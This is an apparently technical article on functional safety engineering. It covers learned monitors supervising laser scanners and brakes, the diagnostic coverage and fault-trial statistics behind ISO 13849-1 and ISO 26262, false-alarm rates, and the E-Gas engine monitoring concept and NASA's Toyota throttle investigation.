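These figures have to reflect the slowest response. A manufacturer that measures *T* must use the highest of ten measurements. Ten are probably enough for a relay, but they could easily miss a rare delay on a busy processor, so the camera's computer needs a guaranteed upper limit on its response time.

The delay also limits how the designer can deal with false alarms. The designer could have the robot stop only after the model has found a person in several successive images. At 30 images per second, however, waiting for three more images takes 100 milliseconds, which adds 160 mm to the distance required between the person and the robot.

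If the hazard moves towards the person, as with an arm on a mobile platform, the standard adds a term for that movement. At a starting speed of 1 m/s, an extra 100 milliseconds then adds at least 260 mm to the required distance.

In the scanner cell, the monitor's computing time is not part of the formula as long as the scanner's stop signal goes straight to the robot. A slow monitor increases how long a failed scanner stays undetected. If people enter at random, once an hour on average, the chance that somebody enters during the delay is about 0.003% for a delay of 100 milliseconds and about 1.7% for a delay of one minute. This chance matters only if the scanner has already failed dangerously, which is rare.

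The monitor can therefore use many scans before raising an alarm, while the camera in the camera cell has to respond after a few images. At 30 milliseconds per scan, the monitor could collect a thousand scans in 30 seconds, with a chance of about 0.8% that somebody walks in before the alarm. That many scans should make it much easier to tell a real fault from a passing disturbance.

### Category 2 with a learned test channel

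The closest conventional equivalent of the scanner cell is Category 2 of ISO 13849-1, the architecture with a functional channel and a separate test channel. The functional channel has three blocks, which in the scanner are the input (the optics and receiver), the logic (the electronics that evaluate the distances) and the output (the pair of safety outputs). The test channel adds two more blocks, the test equipment (here the learned monitor and its computer) and its own output, such as a relay that can cut the robot's power without using the scanner's outputs.

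A bought scanner usually does not need this construction because its manufacturer has already tested and rated it, and the cell's designer accepts the stated failure rate. DGUV calls such a device an encapsulated subsystem because its internal structure is not visible from outside. Category 2 matters when a designer chooses a cheaper sensor without a sufficient rating and relies on the monitor to compensate.

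The details depend on the edition of the standard. According to IBF Solutions' *New EN ISO 13849-1:2023*, CEN, the European standards body, has set 31 May 2026 as the date for withdrawing the 2015 edition. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) explains what changed for Category 2. The old edition required the control system to check the safety function, which some engineers could read as a demand for complete fault detection. The new one requires effective fault detection in the functional channel, with at least 60% in each of the input, the logic and the output. A learned monitor that detects every optical fault but never detects a stuck output therefore does not meet the conditions.

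The required 100 tests per demand limit how long a scanner failure goes undetected. At one demand an hour, the monitor tests the scanner every 36 seconds, so a failure goes undetected for about 18 seconds on average. The chance of a demand in that time is about 0.5%. In the exceptional case of 25 tests per demand, the chance is 2%. DGUV accounts for the less frequent testing by multiplying the calculated failure rate by 1.1.

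A monitor that compares the scanner's readings with the outline of the walls can test the scanner continuously, even when nobody is there. A monitor that uses a camera to check that the scanner's outputs switch off when somebody walks in can test it only once per demand. This second kind of monitor can qualify only under the alternative condition, by detecting the fault at the moment of the demand and stopping the robot in time.

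For that kind of monitor, the delay does count in the distance formula. If the scanner should respond within 150 milliseconds and the monitor waits until 250 milliseconds before cutting the power, the safety distance has to be 160 mm longer. The model also has to recognise people, which makes it a second person detector, so it needs much the same evidence as the model in the camera cell.

The test channel must last more than half as long as the functional channel on average. If a sensor fails dangerously once in a million hours, or about 114 years, its test channel must therefore average more than 57 years. This figure includes only failures of the test channel's parts, which are the monitor's camera, its computer and the relay. A model can overlook an unfamiliar scanner fault while all these parts are working, so that error has to be counted in the test channel's coverage rather than its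 failure rate.

The two channels must also be independent. DGUV accepts test elements inside the functional channel, but the part that evaluates the results must normally be outside it, for example in a separate watchdog. A learned monitor that ran on the scanner's processor and switched the robot off through software alone would not qualify. Even with separate hardware, Category 2 cannot exceed performance level d. DGUV explains that coverage above 90% is difficult to achieve with external test equipment and that a single undetected fault can disable the safety function.

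The 2023 edition is more lenient about the monitor's software. DGUV reports that engineers can apply the software measures for the next lower performance level to the test channel of Category 2, so a monitor in a level d function could follow the measures for level c. But the software section has no specific requirements for AI, and its measures were not written for training data.

Morikawa and Matsubara's *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) connects Category 2 with machine learning the other way round. It puts the learned model in the functional channel and a sufficiently independent monitor, built to the full safety level, outside that channel. In the camera cell, the monitor would have to detect when the model had missed a person. A laser scanner could do that, but a designer who had one might as well let it stop the robot directly.

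### Calculating diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of the performer's dangerous failure rate that the supervisor detects:

diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous failure rate ÷ total dangerous failure rate.

Suppose the cheaper sensor has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in a million hours. If the monitor detects 90% of these failures, the undetected rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in 10 million hours (about 1,140 years of continuous operation). With 99% coverage, it would be one in 100 million hours.

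Detected failures still carry some risk, because somebody may walk in before the monitor reacts. With a test every 36 seconds, the chance of this is 0.5%, which adds about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or less than a twentieth of the undetected rate. Raising the coverage would therefore help much more than making the monitor faster. A full calculation also has to include failures of the monitor itself. An ISO technical report released in March 2026 describes how to do this with Markov models, which track how a system moves between working, failed and detected states.

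Coverage weights each type of fault by how often it occurs. For example, a sensor's dangerous failure rate might be made up of 60% output-stage failures, 30% loss of receiver sensitivity and 10% processor freezes. A monitor that detects every receiver and processor fault but no output fault would then have only 40% coverage, even though it detects two of the three types.

Engineers can often take the coverage value for a conventional test from a table in the standard and support it with a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and what happens when it does. For example, they already know which faults a comparison of two signals will detect. If the test uses a trained model, they can still list the faults, but they have to run a trial to find out which ones the model detects.

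### How many fault trials are enough

In a fault trial, the tester introduces a dangerous fault into the scanner and records whether the monitor detects it. If the monitor's true coverage is *c* and the trials are independent and representative of real failures, the chance that it detects all of *n* faults is *c*ⁿ. A monitor with 90% coverage would detect all of 29 faults with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and one with lower coverage would do so less often. After 29 detections in 29 trials, the tester can therefore claim at least 90% coverage at 95% confidence.

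For another target, the number of trials is the smallest *n* for which *c*ⁿ is at most 0.05. Allowing one miss makes the test longer, and the tester has to decide before starting whether to allow it.

| Coverage to support at 95% confidence | Trials if no miss is allowed | Trials if one miss is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A workshop could run this many trials. For each of the scanner's three blocks, six trials without a miss would support the new edition's 60% minimum for that block. Even 299 trials are manageable if a tester can create the faults quickly.

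The camera cell needs far more testing. Level d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If one person entered every hour and the camera missed one person in 10,000, the failure rate would be 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, the camera would have to miss fewer than one entry in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million trials without a miss, or more than 340 years at one entry an hour.

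A certifier would not make quite this comparison, because the failure rate in ISO 13849-1 covers only failures of parts. The standard handles design errors separately, through rules for specifying, writing and reviewing software. Those rules work reasonably well for a conventional program because a reviewer can compare the code with its specification. A model that overlooks people in dark overalls has no faulty line of code for a reviewer to find, but a worker it misses is in the same danger as if a part had failed.

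The scanner cell needs fewer trials because the scanner provides most of the risk reduction. Its low failure rate comes from known physics, reviewed electronics and component data. The monitor only has to reduce the remaining risk by a factor of ten.

### Why representative faults are hard to find

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the faults in the trials resemble those that will occur in the factory and come in the same proportions. Suppose forklifts knocking the scanner out of position cause a fifth of all dangerous failures, electronic faults cause the rest, and the tester tries only electronic faults. A monitor that detects every electronic fault but never a shifted scanner would have a true coverage of 80%. It would still pass every trial, and running 10,000 trials instead of 29 would make the tester more confident in a coverage figure that is too high.

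Waiting for natural failures would avoid this problem but would take too long. At SICK's rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 scanners would need about 41 years of continuous operation to produce 29 dangerous failures. The tester therefore has to create faults, and tends to choose those that are easy to create, such as covering part of the optics with tape. A receiver that has lost sensitivity over eight years in a hot workshop is much harder to reproduce.

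Test data can also lack independence. If a tester records 29 faults on one scanner in one afternoon, they all share the same unit, walls and light. Testing ten strips of tape on the same cover is closer to running one trial than ten. The worst case for a learned monitor is a test set from the same simulator as its training data, since the model may have learned to recognise dirty lenses only as the simulator renders them.

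DGUV Test's principles for person detection show how the number of trials differs from their range. A test person stands in at least 20 open positions and at least 10 partly concealed ones, each time with and without a high-visibility vest and helmet. That makes at least 60 trials, and the system must detect the person in every one. In at least 20 more trials, the system must not mistake a cylinder for a person.

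If the 60 trials were independent and representative, they would support a detection rate of about 95% at 95% confidence. But the machine stands still during the test, and there is no heavy rain, dust, fog or smoke, all of which occur on building sites. The same person may also take part in every trial. This test is defensible for a system that only assists the driver, but it would be weak evidence for a camera that was a worker's only protection from a robot arm.

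In a better trial plan for the scanner's monitor, the tester would start from the failure analysis, estimate how often each type of fault occurs, and choose trials in those proportions. The trials would include faults of installation and use, such as a shifted bracket, as well as broken parts. The tester could also leave whole types of fault out of the training data and check whether the monitor still detects them. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can claim coverage only for the types on its list and has to assume zero coverage for the rest.

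The result also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the monitor misses a fault and engineers retrain it on that fault, a perfect score on the same 29 trials shows mainly that it has learned to pass those trials. Morikawa and Matsubara point out that nobody can trace the effects of retraining in detail, so engineers must validate the whole learned system again after each change. Each time they retrain the monitor, they therefore need to test it on a new set of faults.

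### When part of a protective device fails

Section 1.4.3 of Annex III in the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), covers protective devices such as the scanner. It requires that the absence or failure of one of their components prevent the machine from starting or stop its moving parts. The rule contains no percentage, so a design with 90% coverage seems to break it in one dangerous failure out of ten.

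In practice, the rule has coexisted with accepted failure rates for years. The outgoing Machinery Directive has the same requirement, and the EU's official list of standards for that directive has included the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 since May 2024. That standard's performance levels set how rare exceptions to the rule must be. Still, the rule's wording makes it hard to defend a design in which a known and reasonably likely fault leaves the robot running.

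In the camera cell, the rule is easy to apply to the hardware. If the lens is covered, a cable breaks or the processor freezes, the system can detect this and stop the robot. But when the model overlooks a person, every component may be working normally, so it is doubtful whether anything has "failed" under the rule. Another part of Section 1.4.3 covers this case by requiring that people cannot reach moving parts while those parts are in motion. The camera's manufacturer has to meet that requirement whatever causes the miss.

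In the scanner cell, a scanner with a sufficient rating meets the rule through its own self-tests, and the learned monitor is an extra. If the designer relies on the monitor to meet the rule, a warning lamp is not enough, because a component failure must stop the robot or keep it from starting. The monitor then arguably becomes a component of the protective device, so its own failure must also stop the robot. Usually, the monitor sends a signal every second or so, and a relay cuts the power if the signal stops. Every crash of the monitor's software would then stop production.

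This signal shows that the monitor's computer is running, but not that the model can still detect faults. A monitor that only gives warnings has a similar weakness. The Regulation requires operators to be able to check warning devices at all times, but pressing a test button shows only that the lamp and its wiring work. A more useful check would run a recording from a faulty scanner through the model at each start-up and confirm that the monitor raises the alarm. This would still show only whether the monitor detects a fault it has detected before.

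## A learned monitor on a mechanical brake

A mechanical brake is easier to damage realistically than a laser scanner. A tester can widen a gap in the brake by turning a screw, and air brakes develop leaks in ordinary service. Researchers have used both kinds of fault to train and test learned monitors. Here a conventional brake performs the safety function, and a trained model estimates its condition from signals such as vibration, sound, pressure or temperature.

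### The air gap of a lift brake

Springs apply a typical lift brake, and electricity releases it. Current in a coil attracts a metal plate, the armature, which lifts the brake shoes off the wheel. When the current stops, the springs press the shoes back. The armature moves across a narrow air gap, whose width can change as the shoes wear or the mechanism goes out of adjustment. In *Sensor-Based Air-Gap Monitoring of Elevator Brakes*, Xing, Feng and Wang (2026) built a monitor for a brake with a permitted gap of 0.30 to 0.40 mm. The brake no longer engaged normally at 0.80 mm.

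The researchers glued an accelerometer to the armature and recorded its vibration 51,200 times a second. Their software finds the moments when the brake releases and engages, extracts about 0.35 seconds of the recording around each impact, and calculates 33 features, such as the impact's peak and total energy. A support vector machine, a long-established type of classifier, then assigns the impact to one of six gap sizes between 0.30 and 0.80 mm.

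Xing and colleagues created the faults themselves by setting each gap with the brake's mounting screws and checking it with a feeler gauge. They recorded 985 brake cycles in 76 files, all on one unloaded machine at one speed. Neighbouring cycles in a file are very similar, so a random split would have tested the model on near-copies of its training data. To avoid this, they put each file entirely in either the training set or the test set. The model classified 79 of 88 releases correctly (89.8%) when they held out the last file for each gap. Mean accuracy fell to 83.6% when they rotated the held-out files through the whole dataset, and they treat this lower figure as the main result.

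The individual errors in the first test allow a rough estimate of the detection rate, which neither figure gives directly. If every gap above 0.40 mm counts as a fault, the test had 28 healthy releases and 60 faulty ones. The model raised no false alarms and missed one to three faults, which gives a detection rate of 95% to 98%. But the 28 healthy releases came from only two files, so they are weak evidence about false alarms over years of service.

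In the rotating test reported by Xing and colleagues, 11.6% of the readings were wrong by at least 0.2 mm, while the whole permitted range is 0.1 mm wide. These readings made up about 70% of all errors, so most of the errors do not seem small, although Xing and colleagues describe them that way. The study does not connect the classification to an alarm or to the lift's controller.

### Listening for leaks on ore wagons

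The Brazilian mining company Vale inspects its ore wagons in batches of 82 to 86. Two inspectors walk along the wagons, about a metre away, and listen for air escaping from the brakes. Vale has to close the neighbouring tracks while they work, and rain can stop the inspection. In *Enhancing Wagon Fault Detection Using Acoustic Signals and Deep Transfer Learning*, Reis, Garcia and Varejão (2026) trained a model to recognise the same sound.

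The researchers used a smartphone and a directional microphone to make 84 recordings of about five seconds each, 42 with a leak and 42 without. The leaks had occurred naturally and were found during routine inspections. The software cuts each recording into one-second pieces and turns each piece into an image showing how loud each pitch is over time. A neural network already trained on ordinary photographs then classifies the image. The researchers kept all pieces of a recording together in either the training data or the test data. Their best network reached a mean accuracy of 97.0% over 30 test rounds, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points. They do not report separate detection and false-alarm rates.

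Natural leaks are better evidence than seeded ones, but with this split the model could have scored well partly by recognising the background noise of particular sessions. According to the study's list of recordings, 22 of the 42 leaks came from a track and a day on which the team recorded no healthy wagon. Splitting the recordings by whole days would have tested whether the model relied on that noise. Reis and colleagues also acknowledge that the same wagon may appear in more than one recording.

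Vale already holds back any wagon with a leaking brake for repair, and would presumably do the same after an alarm from the model. The wagon is already in a safe state because it is standing in a yard, so a false alarm only causes a delay.

### Real-time supervision and wear prediction

The Commission's draft guidelines count both real-time supervision and the detection of worn parts as safety functions, but they are different engineering tasks. A real-time supervisor must detect a fault and bring about a safe state before the next demand on the brake, while a wear prediction must leave a workshop enough time to replace the part.

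Xing and colleagues got much better results from the impact when a lift's brake releases than from the impact when it engages (89.8% against 71.6%, with the best model for each). The brake releases as the car leaves one floor and has to hold it at the next, so a real-time supervisor has only one trip, perhaps ten seconds, to react. If it detected a fault, the controller would have to hold the car with the motor or a second brake and keep the lift out of service.

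Some train brakes have supervision of this kind. In *Anomaly detection of high-speed train braking system based on wireless sensors network*, Debattisti, Zanelli and colleagues (2025) describe self-powered sensors that send temperature, acceleration and pressure readings to a central unit, which raises an alarm in real time if the brakes malfunction. A learned model is not always necessary. *Energy Autonomous Wireless Sensor Nodes for Freight Train Braking Systems Monitoring* proposes simple pressure checks at a few points in a freight wagon's brake, which a small on-board computer could run during the journey.

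Testing a brake before departure leaves more time to respond to a fault, because the train is already standing still and the safe reaction is not to leave. *A risk-based approach to automatic brake tests for rail freight service* (Pfaff, Enning and Sutter, 2022) proposes replacing manual brake tests, which miss certain types of failure, with automatic tests using pressure sensors and a switch that shows whether the brake has released. However, a test before departure cannot find a fault that develops during the journey.

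Wear prediction works on a scale of days or weeks. *AI-Driven Predictive Maintenance with Environmental Context Integration for Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that forecasts when cars will need a service, with a mean error of 12.6 days for one brake service. That error may be acceptable if the workshop replaces brake pads a month early, but the forecast can't be used to decide whether the brake will work at the next junction.

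Forecasts also depend on gradual change. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) assumes that the wear of a truck component never decreases. This is reasonable for a brake pad between replacements, but a hose can burst the day after an accurate forecast. *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance* includes an oil leak in a metro train's air compressor. The train had no warning signal for oil, the leak wrecked the compressor, and the operator had to withdraw the train.

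The two tasks therefore need different evidence. A real-time supervisor needs fault trials like those for the scanner's monitor, along with measurements of its false-alarm rate and slowest response. Testing a wear prediction requires records of parts followed until they wore out. Engineers most need to know how late the forecast can be, which a mean error does not show. A late forecast leaves a worn brake in service, whereas an early one only wastes part of a brake pad. The car study's system predicted all six wear-related services in its field data, but six successes in six trials show only that the detection rate is at least about 60%, at 95% confidence, and not all six services involved brakes.

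The same sensor can be used to schedule maintenance and to decide whether a lift may keep running, but an error can matter more for one use than for the other. In the lift test, the model classified two of the fifteen releases at 0.80 mm as 0.50 mm. If the monitor only schedules maintenance, this error is fairly harmless, since either result would bring a mechanic. If it also controls whether the lift runs, the error leaves the lift in service with a brake that does not engage normally. The model also classified four of the fifteen releases at 0.50 mm as 0.80 mm, which in that case would have shut down a lift that needed only an adjustment.

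### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor checks a brake regularly and a fault is present in one check out of 10,000. The monitor detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks on a healthy brake. In a million checks, 100 would involve a fault, and 99 of those would raise an alarm. The other 999,900 checks would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

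In general, if *p* is the share of checks with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *d* × *p* ÷ (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

When faults are this rare, reducing the false-alarm rate *f* helps far more than raising the detection rate *d*. Perfect detection would add one real alarm per million checks, while halving *f* would remove about 5,000 false alarms. At the original rate, a company looking after 100 lifts would get about 24 false alarms a day.

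Test results tend to hide this problem because researchers collect a much higher proportion of faults than a fleet would have. In *An Explainable AI approach for detecting failures in air pressure systems*, Farea, Mumcuoğlu and Ünel (2025) tested a monitor for the system that supplies a truck's brakes with compressed air, using data from 110 healthy trucks and 30 with natural failures. They report an accuracy of 91.4%, a false alarm rate of roughly 5% and an F1 score of 0.80, which combines the share of faults detected with the share of alarms that are real. These figures imply that the monitor detected about 24 of the 30 faulty trucks and wrongly flagged about 6 of the healthy ones.

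Four out of five alarms in this test were therefore real, but a fifth of the trucks were faulty. In a fleet where one truck in 100 had a failing air system, only about one in eight of the same monitor's alarms would be real. The ore-wagon recordings are even less like normal service, since half of them contain a leak.

### Confirming an alarm

The usual remedy is to act only when several checks agree. The following table continues the example of hourly checks. It assumes that a fault lasts through all the checks and that the checks' errors are independent.

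| Condition for acting | Real alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Share real | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | None |
| Two alarms in a row | 98 | 100 | 50% | 1 hour |
| Three alarms in a row | 97 | 1 | 99% | 2 hours |
| Two alarms in three checks | 100 | 298 | 25% | 1 to 2 hours |

Requiring three alarms in a row almost eliminates false alarms but raises the share of missed faults from 1% to 3%. Requiring only two alarms out of three checks avoids that increase but allows more false alarms. *Anomaly Detection and Root-Cause Determination for Automotive Applications* (Mumcuoğlu, 2025), a thesis on the same truck air systems, similarly sets a threshold for how many flags a vehicle must collect.

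A two-hour delay is acceptable for predicting wear, but a lift that stops every few minutes would make dozens of stops with a failed brake in that time. The monitor could instead check the brake on every trip and act after three trips, although readings taken minutes apart are more likely to share the same error.

Repeating a check does not help with an error that persists. Suppose the sensor has come loose in one healthy installation out of 1,000, and every check there raises an alarm. A million cases would then include about 1,000 false alarms, however often the monitor repeated the check. Even among cases with three alarms in a row, only about 9% would involve a real fault. The monitor can also miss a fault on every check if its model does not recognise that kind of fault.

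The lift data contain signs of such errors. Five of the nine mistakes in the first test came from a single file, recorded at 0.50 mm. Xing and colleagues conclude that some files are harder to classify than others, possibly because of differences in how the brake moved, how firmly the sensor was attached, background noise or temperature. Three readings from one afternoon would share most of these conditions. Removing two suspicious files barely changed the accuracy in the rotating test, so the difficulty was not confined to those two.

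A second check should therefore use a different signal where possible. For the lift, Xing and colleagues propose future checks against the brake's coil current, microswitch timing or armature displacement, none of which would be affected by a loose accelerometer.

In the ore yard, an inspector could listen to the wagons that the model flags. If the model gave false alarms on 3% of healthy wagons and one wagon in 100 leaked, it would flag three or four wagons in a typical batch, and usually at most one of them would have a leak. Checking them would bring people back onto the tracks, which Reis and colleagues wanted to avoid, but for much less time than walking past all 84 would take.

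### Training with few faults

Brake faults are rare in service, so there are few examples to train a model on. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, names the rarity of safety-critical faults as a cause of unreliable detection. Seeding faults, as in the lift study, provides more examples. But turning a screw changes the gap without wearing the brake shoes, so the model doesn't learn how worn shoes affect the vibration.

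Another answer is to start with a network already trained on other data. Reis and colleagues compared networks that started from weights learned on photographs with networks trained from scratch on the wagon recordings. Pre-training raised the accuracy of their best network from 87.5% to 97.0%, and that of a second network from 76.8% to 96.1%. This is good evidence that pre-training helps with a small dataset, although it does not rule out that the networks also learned the background noise.

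Engineers can also train a model mainly on healthy vehicles. Mumcuoğlu used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal signals and reproduces unusual ones badly. It reached an F1 score of 0.75 on the truck air systems, against 0.80 for the model trained with labelled failures. The slightly lower score may be worth accepting because a model of normal behaviour could also detect faults missing from the collected data. However, it could also react to a harmless change, such as a new type of compressor.

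Simulation is another option. *Development of an Operational Digital Twin of a Freight Car Braking System* uses a digital copy of a brake to diagnose faults. A simulator can produce thousands of examples, but only of the faults its designers have put into it.

All these methods make a monitor easier to train, but testing it still requires real faults. With 24 of 30 faulty trucks detected, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. Helm (2025) argues in *Pattern Recognition for Data Driven Maintenance* that many studies rely on highly curated benchmark data and make too little use of a vehicle's history, which limits their value for real metro fleets.

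### Ageing brakes and sensors

Even a well-tested monitor can become less accurate as the brake and the sensor age. On the lift brake, the impact at release generally became stronger as the gap widened. A sensor that lost sensitivity as it aged would measure the impacts as weaker, which could make a wide gap look like a narrow one and hide the brake's wear.

A monitor that regularly relearns what is normal would adjust for slow changes in the sensor, but it would also adjust for slow wear, which it is supposed to detect. It is safer to reset the baseline only after a mechanic has measured the gap and found it within limits. Between these inspections, engineers can look for readings that make no physical sense. If wear never decreases, as Dimidov and colleagues assume for their truck component, an apparent decrease without a repair points to a problem with the sensor or the model.

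Using all three directions of the accelerometer raised the accuracy in the lift study's rotating test from 83.6% to 89.6%. This makes the monitor less dependent on any one direction, but all three share one housing and one layer of glue, so their signals may change together if the glue softens. A separate signal, such as the coil current, would protect better against this.

The evidence on ageing is limited. Xing and colleagues kept the sensor's position, the load and the speed constant, and they list long-term shoe wear and other machines as untested. A convincing trial would follow several brakes and their sensors for years and compare the monitor's readings with a mechanic's measurements at each service.

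### Operators who stop believing alarms

In the example with hourly checks, an operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times out of 100. Mumcuoğlu warns that false alarms and unexplained results can undermine users' trust and delay critical repairs. This is plausible, but in the thesis it is a reason to build better monitors, not a measured result.

One answer is to explain each alarm. The model used by Farea and colleagues shows how much each feature contributed to its decision, and its explanations closely matched a human expert's analysis of the air system. Such explanations could help a mechanic dismiss a false alarm quickly or find a real leak. Researchers would have to test whether they also make operators respond sooner.

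Another answer is to leave fewer decisions to the operator. In one failure in the MetroPT data, an air leak caused large pressure drops and set off an alarm for the driver. The train continued in service, and the air supply later returned to normal. A driver who has seen a problem resolve itself after an alarm has some reason to wait the next time. If the control system held the train at the next station until somebody had checked the brakes, the outcome would not depend on whether the driver trusted the alarm.

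But automatic reactions make false alarms more disruptive. With hourly checks and a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms would shut a lift down about every four days. The designer can avoid this by matching the reaction to the evidence. For example, the system could check one unusual reading with another sensor, call a mechanic at a confirmed reading of 0.50 mm, and keep the lift at the floor with its doors open at a confirmed reading of 0.80 mm.

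## Engine control in cars: three levels of monitoring and the Toyota dispute

Carmakers supervised engine computers with conventional software long before anyone proposed a learned monitor for the job. In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle valve, which controls how much air enters the engine. In newer ones, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer moves the valve with a motor. The German name for this arrangement is E-Gas. *Electronic Accelerator Pedal* explains that the term also covers diesel engines, where the computer controls the injection equipment. A computer error could make the car accelerate on its own, so a working group of German carmakers agreed on a common monitoring concept, which engineers also call E-Gas.

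### The three levels of E-Gas

Level 1 is the ordinary engine software. It reads the pedal, works out how much torque the driver wants, and sets the air, fuel and ignition to produce it. Its safety function is to keep the torque from exceeding what the driver asked for, so it is the performer.

Level 2, a much smaller program on the same processor, supervises level 1. It computes a permissible torque from the pedal position, the engine speed and a few other inputs, such as cruise control. It also estimates the torque the engine is producing. If the estimate stays above the permissible torque for too long, level 2 cuts the power to the throttle motor, and springs return the valve almost to its closed position. Level 3 supervises the processor on which both programs run.

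Suppose the driver presses the pedal a tenth of the way down, and one of its two sensors wrongly reads 60%. Level 1 compares the sensors, finds the mismatch, uses the lower reading, limits the engine's power and turns on a warning lamp. If a programming error defeats this check, the engine starts to deliver the torque for 60%. Level 2 separately evaluates the sensors, also uses the lower reading, and calculates a permissible torque of perhaps 60 newton metres. It estimates that the engine is producing 180, and after a few hundred milliseconds it cuts the power to the throttle motor.

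Level 2 can catch errors in the first calculation, but not errors in the sensor readings that both calculations use. If both sensors failed in the same way, level 2 would compute too high a permissible torque and would not react.

Suppose the sensors are fine but the processor multiplies numbers incorrectly. Level 1 commands too much torque, and level 2 may compute a permissible torque that is just as wrong. In level 3, a separate chip regularly sends the processor a question. To answer it, the processor has to run test calculations with the same kinds of instructions that level 2 uses and confirm that the steps of level 2 ran in the right order. The chip checks whether the answer is correct and arrives at the right time. After several wrong or mistimed answers, it cuts the power to the throttle motor through a connection that doesn't depend on the processor.

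A watchdog is a simpler device, a timer that restarts the processor unless the software resets the timer regularly. It detects a frozen processor, but not one that still resets the timer on schedule while calculating wrongly. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) describes a chip that combines the two methods. The software must reset the timer at particular points in the program, neither too early nor too late, and must also answer the chip's questions. A wrong or mistimed answer opens a separate emergency switch.

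The monitoring chip could also fail, and nobody would notice as long as the processor worked. Under E-Gas, the processor therefore occasionally gives a wrong answer on purpose and checks that the chip counts it as an error. The engine computer also regularly tests whether the chip can still cut the power.

### ISO 26262: fault classes, targets and split requirements

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, first appeared in 2011. Engineers who apply it start from safety goals, such as preventing unintended acceleration, and grade each one by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm, 2018) applies the standard's first phase to the electronic throttle control of a diesel vehicle and derives five safety goals and 204 safety requirements.

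A single-point fault is a fault in a part with no supervisor that violates a safety goal on its own. If a part has a supervisor that detects only some of its faults, the dangerous ones it misses are residual faults under the standard. A failed level 3 chip is a latent fault if neither a supervisor nor the driver detects it in time.

The standard turns these classes into two metrics for hardware:

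single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults ÷ total failure rate)

latent-fault metric = 1 − (rate of latent faults ÷ (total failure rate − rate of single-point and residual faults)).

The first metric resembles diagnostic coverage, but its denominator also includes harmless failures, so a design scores at least as high on this metric as on diagnostic coverage. A third target limits how often random hardware failures may violate the safety goal.

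| ASIL | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Violations of the safety goal per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (recommended) | at least 90% | at least 60% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | at least 97% | at least 80% | below 10⁻⁷ |
| D | at least 99% | at least 90% | below 10⁻⁸ |

If the safety-related hardware of an engine computer has a total failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, ASIL D limits single-point and residual faults to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Latent faults may make up a tenth of the rest, or about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Their limit is higher because they cause harm only in combination with a second fault.

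The supervisor also has a deadline, known in the standard as the fault-tolerant time interval. It runs from when the fault occurs to the earliest point at which it could cause a hazardous event if nothing reacted. Detecting the fault and reaching a safe state must both fit into this interval. A stationary car that suddenly accelerates at 3 m/s² covers about 0.4 metres in half a second and 1.5 metres in a full second, so a slower reaction increases the danger to anyone crossing in front of it. The US rule on accelerator controls requires a passenger car's throttle to return to idle within one second after a single component becomes disconnected.

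ISO 26262 also lets designers split an integrity requirement between two elements. They can divide an ASIL D requirement into two B requirements, C and A, or D and ordinary quality management, which involves no special safety measures. E-Gas designs typically treat unintended acceleration as ASIL B, assign the whole B requirement to level 2, and develop level 1 under quality management. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* describes a similar split in aviation, where the monitor gets the highest of five assurance levels and the complex function it supervises gets the third.

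The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Level 1 and level 2 share a processor, so they are not independent without level 3. Designers also have to keep level 1 from overwriting the memory that level 2 uses.

### Toyota's throttle and the NASA investigation

Toyota's electronic throttle also had several layers of protection, and the dispute over them is the best-documented public argument about whether a car's monitoring worked. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego when a Lexus, made by Toyota, accelerated to more than 100 mph. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled cars over floor mats and, from January 2010, over sticking pedals. Many drivers suspected the electronics, and NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, asked NASA to examine them.

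NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) focuses on the 2005 model-year Camry. A main processor controlled the throttle, but the throttle motor had power only while both that processor and a second one on a separate chip allowed it. The main processor also cut the fuel above 2,500 revolutions per minute if either accelerator pedal sensor indicated that the driver had released the pedal. This worked even if the throttle valve had jammed open.

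NASA found two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without recording a fault. In the first, both pedal sensors are faulty at the same time and send the signals of a pressed pedal. This requires two electrical faults with precise resistances, in the right sequence. In the second, the main processor's software opens the throttle by mistake but still controls fuel and ignition correctly, resets its watchdog on time and communicates normally with the second processor. NASA searched more than 280,000 lines of code for such a malfunction and found none.

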